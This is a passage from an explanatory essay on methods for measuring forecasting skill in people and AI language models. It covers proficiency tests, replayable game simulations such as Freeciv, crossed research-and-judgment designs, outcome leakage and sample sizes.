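Two methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. This can happen because the rules of probability don't determine which forecast to change. If a system gives an event 70% and its opposite 40%, lowering both by five points makes them add up to 100%. But if 70% was right, this makes that forecast worse.

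The most accurate method used the reasons for each forecast. Removing the reasons reduced the improvement in the Brier score from 9.3% to 2.7%. So contradictions were useful mainly as a signal for the system to weigh the evidence again.

Consistency checks are therefore better at finding bad aggregation than at confirming good aggregation. A failure reveals a definite mistake, like the contradictory rain forecasts in St. Louis, but a pass is much less informative, particularly for a system trained to pass.

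### Short tests of ability

Researchers have also tried to measure the skill directly in people by giving them puzzles. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed the hour-long Forecasting Proficiency Test. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, they report that scores on it explain 75% of the differences in people's forecasting accuracy. About two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile.

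That is a very strong result for a one-hour test, but the test includes some real forecasting questions, which measure everything that goes into a forecast, including knowledge. A post about the Forecasting Proficiency Test in the newsletter *Telling the Future* describes an earlier version, which explained more than 60% of the differences. The puzzles alone explained about 40%.

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,194 people took tests that produced 20 scores, then forecast 36 data series. A combined test score correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.67. One of the most informative puzzles tested Bayesian updating and was based on the 1966 experiment by Phillips and Edwards. Another tested denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because 9 is the bigger number.

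The full set of tests takes about 103 minutes, but a few short ones provide most of its predictive power. In an earlier group of 170 people, all the tests together correlated with accuracy at 0.70, and a 17-minute selection correlated at 0.61.

The reasoning, knowledge and open-mindedness tests in the Good Judgment Project explained only about 10% of the differences in accuracy, far less than these puzzles did. The gap may come from who took part and what they forecast. The project's volunteers all had degrees and stayed for two years, so they probably varied less in ability than the 170 people the researchers recruited on Facebook. People who click through an online survey without paying attention will also do badly on both the puzzles and the forecasts, which raises the correlation between the two. And following the news helps less with a one-time survey forecast of a data series than with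 a forecast about a coup.

Raven matrices, a standard intelligence test based on visual patterns, were among the most informative measures. But *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning still predicted accuracy after controls for traditional measures of general intelligence. This is evidence that the test measures a specialized skill as well as intelligence. However, any short intelligence test is an imperfect measure, so a second test of the same general ability would also add some predictive power.

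Merkle and colleagues can't settle this, because their model gives each person a single proficiency score. They accept that this is surely a simplification, but they wanted one number for predicting accuracy. The tests also separate weak forecasters from average ones better than they separate good from excellent. We would probably learn little about current AI systems from most of the tests, since a model that can calculate an exact Bayesian answer will get nearly everything right.

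### Worlds that can be replayed

On a real question, the researcher sees one outcome and never learns the true probability. Suppose it is 50%, and one forecaster says 50% and another says 60%. If the event happens, the 60% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.09, and if it doesn't, the 50% forecast does by 0.11. The 50% forecast is better by 0.01 on average, but chance shifts the difference on any one question by about 0.10. With 400 questions like this, the researcher has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

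If the researcher knew that the true probability was 50%, a single question would be enough to show that one forecast was right and the other was ten points off. Computer games make it possible to know the true probability. Alexander points out that in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, a researcher can load an old save, change exactly one thing and see what difference it makes.

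In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran eight Freeciv games between five computer-controlled civilizations and paused each at turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers and used the share of continuations in which an event happened as its true probability. They gave 24 language models a written report on the game's state and history, and scored forecasts by their squared difference from the true probability, so a perfect forecaster would score 0.

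The models did badly. On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, their average score was 0.141 and the best model scored 0.103, where lower is better. Using the frequency of the same event in the other games as the forecast scored 0.074. The models didn't have those games' records, however, so this comparison partly measures domain knowledge. An experienced Freeciv player, for example, knows that most things grow quickly after turn 60.

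To test how the models respond to new evidence, the researchers then told them one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five points, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the sizes of their revisions were so inaccurate that, on average, revising didn't improve their scores. They scored 0.119 after the update, while a forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. As with the clinicians, much of the error was therefore present before the update.

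Lee and colleagues also used Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, to study rare events. On questions with a true probability of at most 5%, that probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Part of this gap comes from selecting questions for their low true probability, because any forecaster with incomplete information will tend to look too high on them.

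Incomplete information is the main weakness of the approach. The 1,000 continuations start from the full state of the game, but a model sees only the report. Say an army is hidden just outside a city and the city falls in 90% of continuations. If the report doesn't mention the army, 60% may be the best possible forecast, and a model that gives it still loses 0.09. So the score again mixes missing information with poor judgment, which the test was supposed to separate.

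In the epidemic simulation Starsim, Lee and colleagues applied standard epidemic equations to the numbers in the report given to the models. For outbreaks without a vaccine, this produced better forecasts than 17 of the 24 models did, so better forecasts were possible from the information the models had. Some questions in the first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) only checked whether a model had read the report correctly, which can rule out misreading as a source of error. Giving the same model more or less of the game state would show how much each extra piece of information improves its forecasts.

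The simulations may also be in the models' training data, and a game is simpler than a country. But at least one mistake, setting upper estimates too low, also appeared in real data. When the models gave a value that an outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time, Freeciv outcomes 150 turns later exceeded it 56% of the time, and outcomes 20 weeks ahead in historical US measles data exceeded it 82% of the time.

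Scores in the simulated worlds also correlated strongly with two real forecasting leaderboards (0.90 and 0.86) and less strongly with ForecastBench (0.37). General ability could explain much of this, a concern that also comes up with people. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for an index of general AI capability, none of the three correlations was reliably different from zero.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays real events instead. Its agents receive the news of January to March 2026 day by day and can revise their forecasts. This avoids the artificial setting, but each of the 330 questions has only one outcome, so the true probabilities are again unknown.

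### Swapping the research

For real questions, the best available method is probably to have every forecaster judge every forecaster's research. This is a crossed design. A and B each research the same questions, and the researcher saves every page they read but discards their notes and probabilities. New copies of A and B, which can't search, then make forecasts from each set of pages. An invented example gives these Brier scores:

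| | A judges | B judges |
|---|---|---|
| A's research | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| B's research | 0.150 | 0.160 |

Forecasts based on A's research are better by 0.020 than those based on B's, whoever makes them. A's judgment is better than B's by 0.010, whichever research they use. These add up to the gap of 0.030 between A and B working alone, so research accounts for two-thirds of A's lead.

It isn't always this tidy. Suppose the results are these:

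| | A judges | B judges |
|---|---|---|
| A's research | 0.130 | 0.155 |
| B's research | 0.155 | 0.160 |

A and B score the same as before when they work alone, so a leaderboard would look identical. But A's research is now worth 0.025 when A judges it and only 0.005 when B does. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Averaging the two figures, as with the Shapley values for noise and information, gives 0.015 for research, and the same calculation gives 0.015 for judgment. This equal split is misleading because most of A's lead appears only when A does both jobs, so giving B better search tools would hardly help.

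This could happen if A finds facts like the Brazilian climate summit, whose importance B doesn't see, or if A looks for pages that fill gaps in its own knowledge and are less useful to B. Adding pages from a third forecaster would help separate these explanations. If A is also much better than B with those pages, the difference is probably in judgment.

An interaction can also have the opposite pattern. If both mixed cells scored 0.135, either A's research or A's judgment alone would fix most of B's problem.

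Without a crossed design, two systems with similar scores can look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was their most accurate model without search. With search, it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points on the Brier Index. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most, gained the most, and ended up in the same leading group as Opus.

Nobody seems to have run the full design on a large scale. Liptay and colleagues gave four models the same summaries, which covers one row of the table. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) came closer in *ForecastGym*. Every two days, they ran searches on open prediction market questions through four commercial search services and saved the results. Four language models later forecast from the saved results. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best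 and worst models.

This favours the view that forecasting accuracy depends mostly on information. But Tao and colleagues had a separate language model write the searches, so they compared search services rather than forecasters' own research. They also changed one factor at a time from a fixed baseline, so they couldn't detect interactions between factors.

### Who writes the evidence packs

The results of any fixed-evidence test depend on what is in the evidence pack. In a crossed design, it is better to pass on full pages than summaries, because a summary already contains some of the weighing of evidence. However, long packs may favour models that handle long texts well.

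The evidence pack needs some cleaning. Tao and colleagues removed items that showed the question's market price, because a model could copy it. They also merged near-duplicates so that repeated coverage would not count as extra evidence. But noticing that two newspapers are carrying the same leak is one of the harder parts of aggregation, so a test of that step should probably leave near-duplicates in.

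Any people who write the packs shouldn't know the outcomes. Someone who knows that the Brazilian bill passed is more likely to include the climate summit, and a forecaster who uses it will seem to have better judgment than they do. People who write the questions shouldn't know the outcomes either, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs were written with outcomes visible.

No pack can remove what the judges already know, so researchers could run the test twice, once with the pages alone and once with a short briefing added on relevant history, such as how often this union's threats have led to strikes. If the gap between Mara and Jonas closes when Jonas gets the briefing, the cause was knowledge. Researchers could also replace names with invented ones, as Samanta and colleagues did with films, but that would remove most of what makes a question political.

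### Leaked outcomes

When researchers use events that have already happened, the evidence can reveal the outcome. Search engines can limit results to pages from before a certain date, but a page can keep its old date after someone updates it. For example, someone may add the result to a preview of a football match. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches with date filters after the questions had closed, the results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

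Saving the search results while the questions are still open keeps out later information, but researchers then have to wait for the outcomes. Freezing only the pages can still let that information in. Wang and colleagues point out that Liptay's team ranks its frozen pages with live Google searches, so later events can move a page to the top.

Wang and colleagues wanted to search the live web as of past dates, so they had a language model check each page for information from after the date in question. The checker is not given the question or the answer. A checker given the answer may block an honest prediction because it matches the answer, as another team's filter did with a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. Wang and colleagues' checker withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When they rechecked 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort, they found 14 that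 the checker had let through but that appeared to reveal later events.

In a crossed design, leaks would distort the two abilities in different ways. If A finds a page that reveals the result, everyone who reads A's pages will forecast well, and A will look like a better researcher than it is. If B learned the outcome in training, it will forecast well with anyone's pages and look like a better judge than it is. Having each model forecast without any pages would help detect the second problem, because a model that does suspiciously well without evidence probably learned the outcomes in training.

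### How many questions

According to the *Telling the Future* post about the Forecasting Proficiency Test, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. Distinguishing between good AI systems takes many more questions because the differences between them are much smaller.

Liptay and colleagues compared two Gemini versions on about 1,400 questions, and the newer version led by 0.009. The confidence interval around that lead implies that the difference between the two models' scores on a single question had a standard deviation of about 0.13. With that much variation, a test needs about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.010, such as the difference in judgment between A and B. With the 144 questions that Tao and colleagues scored, only differences above about 0.02 would be distinguishable from chance.

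Interactions are even harder to detect. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its random error is about twice that of an average effect. Detecting an interaction the same size as an average effect therefore usually takes about four times as many questions. A crossed design with a few hundred questions could miss a serious interaction and wrongly make the first table look right.

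Questions whose outcomes depend on each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. The four results on AI progress in the 2022 tournament are an example. A thousand questions about the same election may provide little more information than a few dozen independent ones.

Repeated runs help with a different problem, which is inconsistency. A standard deviation of 8 points between runs adds at least 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, more than half the size of the 0.010 difference in judgment between A and B. Averaging four runs cuts this added error by three-quarters. But the average hides the inconsistency, so researchers should also report scores for single runs. The difference between the single-run and averaged scores measures how much of a forecaster's error is noise.
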